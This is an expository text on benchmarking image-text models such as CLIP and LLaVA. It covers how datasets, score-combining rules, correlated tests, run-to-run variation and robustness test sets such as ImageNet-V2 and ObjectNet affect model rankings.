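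In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested ten such models on ImageNet, flowers, car models and Caltech-101. All did worse than CLIP, even though several used CLIP as their image encoder. On ImageNet, GPT-4 scored 60.6% when given the full list of classes, compared with 74.8% for CLIP. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model built on the same CLIP encoder, scored 22.8% when answering in free text.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the scoring method explained LLaVA's low accuracy. Likelihood scoring raised accuracy to 35.3%. Correcting for names to which the model assigns high probability even without the image raised it to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP. Shortening the list from 100 options to two reduced the gap from 46 points to 6, but with two options LLaVA still made about 24 times as many errors as CLIP.

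LLaVA's language model keeps most of the information from the image encoder, since a linear probe on its last layer reached 77.1% on ImageNet. LLaVA can also classify accurately by producing text. Training it to write the class names of ImageNet's training images raised its accuracy to 85.7%, about the same as CLIP with a trained linear classifier.

LLaVA had lacked training that connected images with the right names. It scored 82.7% on ImageNet classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on those that occurred fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy did not follow these frequencies, which suggests that the rare classes were not simply harder to recognise. On the other three datasets, training on captions that contained the class name worked nearly as well as training on classification examples, so including the name mattered more than the format of the data.

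### Where newer models stand

By 2026 the gap had narrowed but not closed. On Kisel and colleagues' corrected labels, GPT-4o reached 82.4% and the largest SigLIP 2 reached 87.1%. Qwen3-VL scored 76.7%, 10 points below the SigLIP 2 model whose type of image encoder it uses, so the problem that Zhang and colleagues described persisted in a much newer model. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because they had technical problems accessing it, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

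Models that answer in words also have different strengths. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a small CLIP model on about 1,000 images sampled from each dataset, and gave those three the full list of classes.

| Dataset | CLIP, small | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL Max | LLaMA 3.2 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 18.9% | 71.1% | 47.1% | 37.1% |
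| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 21.6% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 89.0% | 87.9% | 77.6% | 36.7% |

In Mesabah and colleagues' comparison, CLIP is competitive only on everyday objects. The comparison overstates the difference between the two kinds of model on digits, where Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model had already reached 88% in 2021. Mesabah and colleagues used a much smaller CLIP model with a single generic prompt template. Replacing the class names with short descriptions of the digits raised its score from 21.6% to 32.7%.

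The scores of the other three models also depend on wording. Mesabah and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the question, and in their full-scale tests the standard deviation of accuracy across versions ranged from 2.8 to 17 points. The table uses the first version, which happened to be the best for all three models on traffic signs.

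## Averages and rankings across datasets

Even when prompts, labels and answer formats are fixed, a single ranking of models can depend on how an evaluator combines their scores across datasets. Developers usually take the macro average, but other rules are just as easy to compute and can reverse the order of two models.

### Five rules for combining scores

Let sₖ be a model's score on dataset k, nₖ the number of test images, cₖ the chance level, and K the number of datasets.

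- **Macro average:** (1/K) Σₖ sₖ. A point gained on one dataset is worth as much as a point gained on any other.
- **Average over images:** Σₖ nₖsₖ / Σₖ nₖ, the share of all test images that the model gets right. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so this rule assumes that larger test sets represent more important tasks.
- **Chance-corrected mean:** the mean of (sₖ − cₖ)/(1 − cₖ), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. This rule assumes that going a tenth of the way from guessing to perfection is equally valuable on every dataset.
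- **Mean rank:** the average of a model's positions when each dataset ranks all the models, with 1 as the best. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30.
- **Win count:** the number of datasets on which one model beats another. It also ignores the size of the lead.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a rule ordinal if it depends only on which model beats which on each dataset, and cardinal otherwise. Mean rank and win count are ordinal, and the other three are cardinal.

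The table applies all five to two invented models on three tests. The tests have the same numbers of classes and images as ImageNet (1,000 classes and 50,000 images), the texture dataset DTD (47 classes and 1,880 images) and PatchCamelyon (2 classes and 32,768 images). The average over images weights each test by its number of images.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 1,000 classes | 70% | 68% |
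| Test with 47 classes | 50% | 48% |
| Test with 2 classes | 52% | 55% |
| Macro average | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| Average over images | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| Chance-corrected mean | 41.0% | 41.6% |
| Mean rank | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Wins | 2 | 1 |

Only the chance-corrected mean ranks Y first. Subtracting the chance level lowers both models' scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Dividing by 1 − c changes the ranking because it doubles the gap on the two-class test and leaves the gap on the 1,000-class test almost unchanged. Y's three-point lead on the two-class test then counts as six points, which outweighs X's two leads of about two points each.

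It is debatable whether a three-point gain on a two-class test should count as six. Going from 52% to 55% covers 6% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, whereas a two-point gain on ImageNet covers only 2%. But correcting for chance also doubles the random fluctuations in the two-class score.

The average over images has a more practical weakness. The 35 classification tasks in DataComp, the 38-task panel by Gadre and colleagues, have about 688,000 test images in total. Two datasets, SUN397 (scenes) and Camelyon17 (lymph node slides), hold 28% of these images, while KITTI holds 0.1%. All of DataComp's models scored close to chance on Camelyon17, yet an average over images would give it 12% of the total weight, compared with 3% in a macro average over the same 35 tasks.

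*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) criticises the macro average, arguing that benchmarks follow "unspoken utilitarian principles" because they add up scores much as a utilitarian adds up people's welfare. An old objection to utilitarianism is that one person's happiness and another's may have no common unit. DataComp's average has no common unit either, because it mixes plain accuracy on 27 tasks with other measures. Its score for wildlife cameras balances missed animals against false alarms, while its Dollar Street score accepts an answer if any of the model's five best guesses is right. Ten points on one of these measures may be much easier to gain than ten points on another.

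### How a third model can reverse a ranking

Ordinal rules avoid the problem of units, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose we add two models to the comparison between X and Y. They score 53% and 54% on the two-class test and trail both X and Y on the other two tests. X drops from second to fourth on the two-class test, so its mean rank worsens from 1.33 to 2.00. Y's mean rank stays at 1.67, which puts Y ahead of X.

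The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that voting systems based on rankings cannot avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate Arrow's theorem for benchmarks, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. One would like a rule to meet four conditions:

1. No single dataset determines the overall order by itself.
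2. A model that beats another on every dataset also ranks above it overall.
3. The order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each dataset, and not on any third model.
4. The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of results, with at least three datasets and three models.

No ordinal rule can meet all four conditions. Mean rank fails the third, as X and Y show. Win counts meet it, since a comparison of two models ignores all others, but they may not produce a ranking. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five, so each model loses to another on most tasks.

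The theorem does not cover cardinal rules such as the macro average. Adding models to a table never changes the order of X and Y by macro average, because each model's average depends only on its own scores. This is an advantage over mean rank, particularly in research papers, where authors choose which competing models to include.

Zhang and Hardt tested how much a ranking can depend on which models it includes, using eleven ordinal benchmarks for language, code and image-generation models. On each benchmark, they took the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for a set of additions that would reorder that top fifth as much as possible. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one leading model by at least half the length of the top-fifth list. Because they chose the additions to maximise reordering, an ordinary new entry would usually change the ranking less.

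However, adding a single model can be enough to reorder the others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 language models on a history test by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects, and cycles like the one among the three models above in 51.

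Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless argue that Arrow's theorem does not discredit benchmarks. The fourth condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real results are more orderly. For example, models might lie on a line from those best at recognising objects to those best at reading text. If each dataset favoured one point on the line, and models ranked lower as one moved away from that point in either direction, pairwise comparisons would never form a cycle.

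For 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%), the rankings in their data had this structure in all 57 subjects. This supports their point that a consistent ranking is often possible, but an evaluator still has to check for one. Their rankings came from different measures on the same subject, such as accuracy and speed, so we can't infer from this figure how often rankings of image-text models on different datasets would have this structure.

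### Diverse panels and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt devised a separate test for them. They asked how much altering the datasets could change a ranking by macro average while keeping the order of the models on each dataset the same.

They altered a dataset by replacing some of its labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels stays unchanged, a score s becomes αs + (1 − α)p, where p is the score against random labels. Because p is the same for every model, the models keep their order on that dataset, but every gap between them is multiplied by α. In effect, the dataset has less weight in the average. In the example above, X leads Y by two points on each of the first two tests and trails by three on the third. Replacing 30% of the labels on the first two tests would cut X's leads to 1.4 points each, and Y would then have the higher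 average.

Zhang and Hardt then searched for the amounts of noise that changed each benchmark's overall ranking most, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models. Diversity runs from 0 (every task gives the same ranking) to 1 (the rankings are as varied as random ones). The table gives their results for three language benchmarks.

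| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the cardinal benchmarks in the study, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that swapped order and 0.77 with the largest move. The second measure depends on a single model, which may be why GLUE looks stable by one measure and unstable by the other. These correlations are mostly evidence about language benchmarks, because only one of the seven real benchmarks, VTAB, concerns images, and it has just 16 models.

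Zhang and Hardt measure a benchmark's diversity by how much model rankings differ between its tasks, not by the variety of its subject matter. They count VTAB among the less diverse benchmarks, even though it includes pets, satellite images and mazes. Some of the methods tested on VTAB may be so much better than others that they win on most kinds of task.

The test is severe because it lets someone randomise almost all of a dataset's labels and choose the most damaging combination. When at least 10% of the labels on every task had to stay unchanged, the largest change in rank on the real benchmarks still ranged from 18% to 71% of the table. No one would deliberately add so much noise, but giving every dataset equal weight is also arbitrary, and the results indicate how much the rankings depend on that choice.

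Stability alone is not a reason to prefer a narrow panel. A panel that included the same dataset twenty times would be perfectly stable but no more informative than a single test. When the better model varies from one dataset to another, that variation is useful information, and an overall ranking hides it. The main exception is a model that leads on every dataset, which stays first by macro average whatever weights the evaluator chooses.

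### Tasks that do not move

Some tasks barely affect the ranking but still affect the average. On five of DataComp's 38 tasks, every model scores close to chance. If a new training method adds three points to each of the other 33 scores, the macro average rises by 3 × 33/38, or 2.6 points. The average understates any uniform gain on those 33 tasks by about 13%.

Gadre and colleagues kept these tasks because leaving them out made little difference, which is a good reason if the purpose is to rank models. Five tasks on which all models score nearly the same add nearly the same amount to every average, so they rarely change the order.

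The average is an imperfect measure of ability because a model can earn part of it by guessing. Guessing on five of the 38 tasks gives scores of 12.5%, 16.7%, 25%, 50% and 50%, which together add 4.1 points to the average. DataComp's smallest unfiltered model averages 13.2% across the 38 tasks and scores 2.5% on ImageNet, so nearly a third of its average could come from such guessing.

The amount of dilution also depends on which datasets are in the panel. Zhao and colleagues evaluated SuperCLIP on 38 datasets, as DataComp does, but their selection includes more questions about the position and orientation of objects. Most of their models stay close to chance on at least nine of the datasets, so a uniform gain on the rest raises the average by only about three quarters as much. Scores near chance can also differ widely between models. On KITTI, two of their small CLIP models scored 20.4%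 and 39.5%, a difference that shifts the 38-dataset average by half a point, which is at least as large as some published improvements.

Tasks that do separate the models can also have little effect on the average if the panel has only a few of them. DataComp includes only three retrieval tasks. One of its largest models, trained on the public dataset LAION-2B, averaged 61.9% on these three and 62.1% overall. Another, trained on DataComp's own filtered data plus four outside sources, averaged 53.9% on retrieval and 65.9% overall. The second model's 8-point deficit on retrieval lowers its overall average by only 0.6 points. The first model is probably the better choice for an image search engine, despite its lower overall average.

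### Two recent averages

Close averages often hide much larger differences on individual datasets. With the improved prompts, Mahmood and colleagues' Hyper3-CLIP averaged 47.84% over 16 datasets, against 47.41% for the best earlier model, UNCHA. They name three datasets as weaknesses, which test recognition of textures, satellite images (EuroSAT) and the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows the datasets with the largest differences in either direction.

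| Dataset | Hyper3-CLIP | UNCHA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 39.66% | 30.75% | +8.91 |
| Pets | 62.57% | 57.10% | +5.47 |
| Dishes | 67.31% | 64.10% | +3.21 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 48.94% | 52.70% | −3.76 |
| EuroSAT | 28.52% | 41.30% | −12.78 |

Hyper3-CLIP beats UNCHA on ten datasets and loses on six, and it also leads by macro average and mean rank. Its macro-average lead is 0.43 points, or 0.36 after correcting for chance. The correction makes little difference because every test has at least ten classes. Hyper3-CLIP's mean rank among the four models compared is 1.56, against 1.69 for UNCHA.

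The choice of datasets matters more. Without the flowers dataset, UNCHA would lead by 0.14 points, and without EuroSAT, Hyper3-CLIP's lead would triple to 1.3 points. Hyper3-CLIP's score on flowers also depends heavily on the prompt template, so the overall ranking depends on one of the least stable datasets. Hyper3-CLIP leads overall but is clearly the worse choice for satellite and aerial images, since UNCHA averages 8 points more on the two datasets of such images.

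The tables in Zhao and colleagues' SuperCLIP paper contain a more extreme case. One large CLIP model was trained only on original web captions, and another on a mixture in which about a fifth of the captions were machine-written. The second model's average over the 38 datasets is one point higher. But on a single dataset, it scores 59.8% and the first model scores 4.8%. This 55-point difference adds 1.4 points to the second model's average, which is more than its lead. On the other 37 datasets, the second model is behind by an average of 0.4 points.

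The dataset is Diabetic Retinopathy, in which a model grades the severity of an eye disease from photographs of the retina. It seems unlikely that the second model learned about eye disease from a few machine-written captions. A third CLIP model, trained only on machine-written captions, makes that explanation even less plausible.

| Share of machine-written captions | Diabetic Retinopathy | ImageNet | Car models |
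|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
| About a fifth | 59.8% | 64.0% | 76.2% |
| All | 72.0% | 25.1% | 10.4% |

The third model is by far the worst on ImageNet and cars but the best at grading eye disease. Zhao and colleagues' own large model, trained on the same machine-written captions, scored only 7.0% on the retina photographs, so training on these captions does not reliably lead to a high score.

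A simpler explanation is that each model tends to give certain answers whatever the photograph shows. Choosing at random among the dataset's five grades would give about 20% accuracy however common each grade is, so neither 4.8% nor 59.8% looks like random choice. If the third model always gave the same grade, that grade would make up 72% of the dataset. A model that gave this grade for 80% of photographs, regardless of what they showed, and spread its other answers evenly across the other four grades would score about 59%, close to the second model's result. A model that nearly always gave a rare grade could score 4.8%.

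A preference for one answer could therefore explain all three scores without any skill at grading retinal images. Confirming this would require the frequency of each grade and the models' answers, but Zhao and colleagues' tables list only accuracies. Correcting for chance would not remove the problem. It would turn 59.8% into 49.8%, as if the model were halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and widen the gap between the first two models from 55 points to 69.

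Mean per-class accuracy would be a better measure here. It averages the accuracies on the separate classes, so a model that always predicts the same grade out of five scores 20%, however common that grade is. Mahmood and colleagues use this measure for all 16 of their datasets, and Gadre and colleagues use it for four of theirs.

### Averages within a dataset

The score on a single dataset is itself an average over images, so it can hide differences between groups of images. A common remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

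Dollar Street includes household items from homes without internet access. Networks trained on ImageNet recognise the dataset's items better as household income rises. Gadre and colleagues found a similar bias in their image-text models, which scored lowest on items from poorer households. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was smaller than for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but it widened as the models' average accuracy rose.

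The gap between average accuracy and accuracy for the poorest households can widen even when models get better at recognising those households' belongings. If average accuracy rises by ten points and accuracy for the poorest group by six, the gap grows by four points. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the benefit to poorer households. DataComp partly guards against this by using worst-group accuracy as the Dollar Street score, but that score makes up only one thirty-eighth of the overall average.

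The pattern did not recur on GeoDE, which has equal numbers of images from six world regions. Gadre and colleagues found smaller gaps there, and accuracy rose steadily in all regions as they scaled up training. The contrast may mean income affects these models more than region does, but the two datasets also differ in their objects and in how their creators collected the images. Gadre and colleagues warn that their models may have geographic biases that GeoDE does not reveal.

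Worst-group accuracy can hide losses too. Gadre and colleagues tested how often two of their models predicted the annotated gender of faces in the FairFace dataset, while cautioning that such categories are problematic and that they do not endorse this use. Adding outside training data raised overall accuracy from 91.7% to 93.9%, and raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of race and gender from 79.3%, for Black men, to 89.2%. But accuracy for Black women fell from 95.4% to 89.2%.

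## How many independent tests a panel contains

If a model's score on one dataset largely predicts its scores on the others, an average over 38 datasets provides less evidence than an average over 38 independent tests would.

### How well ImageNet predicts the average

Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between their models' ImageNet accuracy and their average over all 38 tasks, where a correlation of 1 would put the models exactly on a rising line. This makes the other 37 tests seem almost pointless, although part of the agreement is built in because ImageNet is one of the 38 tasks and six others are altered or newly collected counterparts of it.

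The wide range of models also raises the figure. The weakest model that Gadre and colleagues list scored 0.2% on ImageNet and the strongest 79.2%. A model that has learned almost nothing does badly on nearly every dataset, so including such models makes the datasets agree. The following formula shows the size of the effect:

r = bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy among the models, b is how many points the average rises for each point of ImageNet accuracy, and τ is the typical distance of a model from the line. Suppose b is 0.7 and τ is 2 points. If σ is 20 points, the correlation is 0.99. If σ is 1 point, the correlation is 0.33, although ImageNet accuracy predicts the average with the same error.

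The same thing happens in DataComp's own results. In their main tables for the competition's two tracks, Gadre and colleagues list 11 models trained at the largest scale. The correlation between these models' ImageNet accuracy and their 38-task average is 0.78. It falls to 0.57 without the weakest and strongest models, and the remaining nine all score between 75.5% and 77.6% on ImageNet. Both correlations are rough because there are so few models, but developers usually have to choose between models about this close in accuracy.

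Two of the nine models rank in opposite order on the two measures. Gadre and colleagues trained one on their filtered data plus four outside sources, and the other on the same mixture with the outside data repeated six times.

| | Outside data once | Outside data six times |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet variants | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| VTAB tasks | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Retrieval | 53.9% | 55.2% |
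| Average over 38 tasks | 65.9% | 64.9% |

Repeating the outside data raised ImageNet accuracy by a point and lowered the average by a point. The loss on the 13 VTAB tasks is large enough to account for the whole drop in the average. However, all the models score close to chance on four of those tasks, where a bias toward one answer can move a model's score by many points. The best model on ImageNet can therefore differ from the best model on average, but the lower average here may not reflect a real loss of ability.

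Correlations between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on single datasets vary widely, and a few are negative. Gadre and colleagues note that where the correlation is close to zero, the models are often guessing. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a dataset adds something new, since random guessing would also produce one.

### Datasets collected for practical use

The choice of datasets also affects how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on the others. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's earlier study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They then chose six datasets whose creators had collected images for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on each. The table gives the results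 for networks above 70%, with each task's measure rescaled to 0–100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
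| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Leaving out the weaker networks lowers the correlations, as it does for DataComp. The last column is better evidence, because a narrower range does not by itself reduce the slope of a linear relationship. On cassava leaves, a ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of only 0.2 points.

EuroSAT is a special case because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% there. The eye disease task still had room for improvement, and Fang and colleagues improved their results on it with larger images, more varied alterations of the training images and extra data. In the public competition for that task, ResNet-50 then scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while the winning entry scored 0.936.

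Fang and colleagues suspect that a large enough model trained on enough web data will do well on almost any dataset taken from the web, but not necessarily on others. They ruled out the number of classes as the main reason some datasets don't follow ImageNet, because accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, still followed ImageNet accuracy closely in their set-up. Visual similarity to ImageNet is also a poor guide, because progress on ImageNet helped more with microscope slides than with cassava photographs, even though the photographs look more like ImageNet's pictures.

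The six datasets also share something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture. Fang and colleagues found that, on all of them except EuroSAT, a network's average over the other practical datasets helped to predict its score even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. This is a good reason to include such datasets in a panel, although the result mainly concerns network designs pretrained on ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues compared CLIP models with networks of the same design, CLIP's pretraining data helped on three of the six datasets.

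*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested image-text models alongside other kinds, using probes on frozen features. Across 46 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average score over nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising animal behaviour in drone footage. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65), though the paper elsewhere gives 0.82 and 0.55 for the same comparison. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks.

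### The effective number of tests

Suppose we want to know how much better one model is than another over some wide range of tasks. On each dataset, the gap between them equals the overall gap plus a deviation peculiar to that dataset. Averaging over many datasets cancels the deviations, but only to the extent that they are independent. If each of n deviations has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

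(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent deviations would give s²/n. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, derives this result for equally correlated units. For 38 tests with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 38/19.5, or about 2. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly raises the effective number, because it can never exceed 1/r. Doubling the panel to 76 tests would raise it from 1.95 to 1.97. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number for the original 38 tests would be about eight.

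The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that all the deviations vary equally and that every pair of datasets has the same correlation, whereas real panels contain clusters. Suppose the deviations on ImageNet and its six counterparts had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and those on the other 31 tasks were independent of them and of each other. That one cluster would reduce the 38 tests to the equivalent of about 19 independent ones.

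The result also depends on which correlation is used as r in the formula. Across a mix of weak and strong models, raw scores on most datasets correlate because strong models tend to do better everywhere. That correlation is evidence of a general difference between the models, and using it as r would wrongly count it as redundancy. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated judgements by language models. When correct and incorrect answers were pooled, two models' repeated judgements appeared much more correlated than those of the other models. The difference disappeared when the two groups of answers were analysed separately.

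Some researchers instead count the separate directions in which scores vary. For n equally correlated tests, their measure is n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), which gives 3.7 for 38 tests with a correlation of 0.5. *BenchScope* (2026) applied it to six language benchmarks and found about 1.7 effective dimensions. Two of the six were near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.96, while another pair had a correlation of only 0.32. The calculation used 4,576 models, so differences in their general strength may have lowered the result.

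A test can still be useful if it resembles one already in the panel. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) point out that listing the same results twice only gives them extra weight, whereas a related benchmark can supply a new measurement. They ranked AI models by developer-reported scores, first on ten selected benchmarks and then on a much larger pool, and checked both rankings against held-out benchmarks. In their stricter comparison, using the larger pool raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions did not improve this prediction, but it made the ranking more stable when they added copies of existing benchmarks. Models then moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

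The closer the models are in performance, the more tests a panel needs to rank them. *STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for data in tables, shows mathematically that the expected disagreement between two independent panels of equal size shrinks exponentially as the panels grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. A panel may therefore be large enough to separate a good model from a poor one but too small to rank the top two.

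### Uncertainty from test images and training runs

Each score also has a sampling error, because another set of test images from the same source would give a slightly different result. The earlier range for guessing models used the standard error, which for any accuracy p on n independent images is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is about 1.7 points on KITTI's 711 images at 30% accuracy, and about 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images at 75%. The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so a three-point difference could easily be chance on KITTI but not on ImageNet.

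Most of this sampling error cancels in the average. Even if every score were 50%, where the error is largest, a plain average of accuracy over DataComp's 35 classification tasks would have a standard error of only about 0.1 points. Worst-group scores are less certain because they rest on fewer images. The 0.1 points covers only the choice of images, not how the result would change with different datasets or a second training run.

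Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe can produce models with different scores. Using the same image encoder, Char and colleagues reported 38.4% with a smaller text encoder and 37.6% with a larger one. Each figure is an average over three runs that differed only in the random seed.

| Run | Smaller text encoder | Larger text encoder | Difference |
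|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.70% | 37.68% | 1.02 |
| Second | 38.23% | 37.15% | 1.08 |
| Third | 38.25% | 37.93% | 0.32 |

These are averages over 30 zero-shot tasks. The smaller text encoder scored higher in all three comparisons, but its lead varied from 0.3 to 1.1 points. A statistical test on the three differences gave a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the smaller encoder had no real advantage. When Char and colleagues trained the design with the larger text encoder again in a separate batch of experiments, it averaged 37.0%, almost a point below the third run in the table. They attribute such differences to how the software divided the data among processors and to small irregularities in the processors' calculations.

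Run-to-run variation of this size is several times larger than the sampling error of the average, and adding test images does not reduce it. Many published improvements in panel averages are no larger than this variation. For example, SuperCLIP's smaller model gained an average of 1.1 points across 38 datasets. Larger models trained on more data may vary less between runs, but checking this requires more than one run of each method.

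### Counting wins across tasks

Researchers can't always afford several training runs, so Char and colleagues also used a sign test, which asks whether one model wins on more tasks than luck would explain. It leaves out ties and treats each remaining task as a coin toss. For w wins out of N tasks, where w is more than half of N, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σₖ C(N, k) / 2ᴺ, for k from w to N

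where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of N. A model that wins 20 of 30 tasks gets a p-value of about 0.10. Many researchers treat only values below 0.05 as significant, so winning two thirds of 30 tasks would not be enough.

The test assumes the tasks are independent. But a model that improves on ImageNet will probably also improve on sketches of the same classes, so counting both as separate wins exaggerates the evidence. Char and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they averaged the results on the seven ImageNet-derived datasets into one unit and those on the four retrieval tasks into another, leaving 21 units. Winning 14 of 21, again two thirds, gives a p-value of about 0.19.

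Grouping changed some of their conclusions. The table shows three comparisons between CLIP models that differ in encoder size or in the penalty on large weights.

| Comparison | Wins out of 30 | p | Wins out of 21 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized image encoder: stronger penalty on text encoder or on image encoder | 25 | below 0.001 | 17 | 0.007 |
| Larger image encoder: the same comparison | 23 | 0.005 | 15 | 0.078 |
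| Larger image encoder: large text encoder with stronger penalty, or small text encoder | 22 | 0.016 | 13 | 0.383 |

In the last comparison, the first model must have won at least nine of the 11 tasks in the two groups, but at most 13 of the other 19. Most of the apparent significance came from counting closely related tasks separately.

The grouped test is still imperfect. Some of the 21 units remain related, such as the two CIFAR datasets or the two sets of digits. Char and colleagues also chose which models to compare after seeing all the results, which makes small p-values more likely. Like the win counts used to rank models, the test ignores the size of each win. When each model comes from a single training run, a lucky run can help it on many tasks at once. A small p-value is then evidence that one trained model is better than the other on tasks like these, but not that its training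 method would produce the better model again.

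## What the robustness test sets show

Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on sketches or new photographs of the same classes. Scores on these ImageNet variants therefore add little information unless a model departs from this pattern. CLIP departed from it by a wide margin in 2021, and its scores on the variants are a large part of the case that image-text models generalise better than earlier classifiers.

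### Five test sets built around ImageNet

Each of the five test sets below keeps some or all of ImageNet's classes and changes the images. Radford and colleagues used them, along with two sets of video frames, to compare their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet. The two models have the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | Images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
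|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs from the web | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

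ImageNet-V2, the new test set by Recht and colleagues, differs least from the original ImageNet. It also tests whether researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. The images in ImageNet-Sketch lack colour and most texture, while ImageNet-R changes the style or material.

ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so they need not look unusual. The labelled images came from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites.

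Scores in different rows are not directly comparable. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have only 200 classes each, and ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. With fewer classes, a model has fewer wrong answers to choose from, which may partly explain why CLIP scores higher on artworks than on ImageNet.

### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a variant, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this example to separate robustness from accuracy. They defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy under distribution shift minus the accuracy that its score on a reference dataset predicts:

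ρ(f) = a₂(f) − β(a₁(f))

Here a₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the reference dataset, usually ImageNet, and a₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. If the shifted set has fewer classes, a₁ covers only those classes. The prediction β comes from a line fitted to reference models, in this case 78 ordinary networks trained on ImageNet:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

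Here w and b are the slope and offset of the line, and expit is the inverse of the logit. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. On this scale, the ImageNet scores of the 78 networks predicted their ImageNet-V2 scores almost perfectly.

Suppose w is 1 and the line passes through the ResNet-101's scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The line then predicts 64.3% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet, and 83.5% for one that scores 90%, so the predicted drop shrinks from 11.9 points to 6.5. CLIP scores 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, which gives it an effective robustness of 5.8 points.

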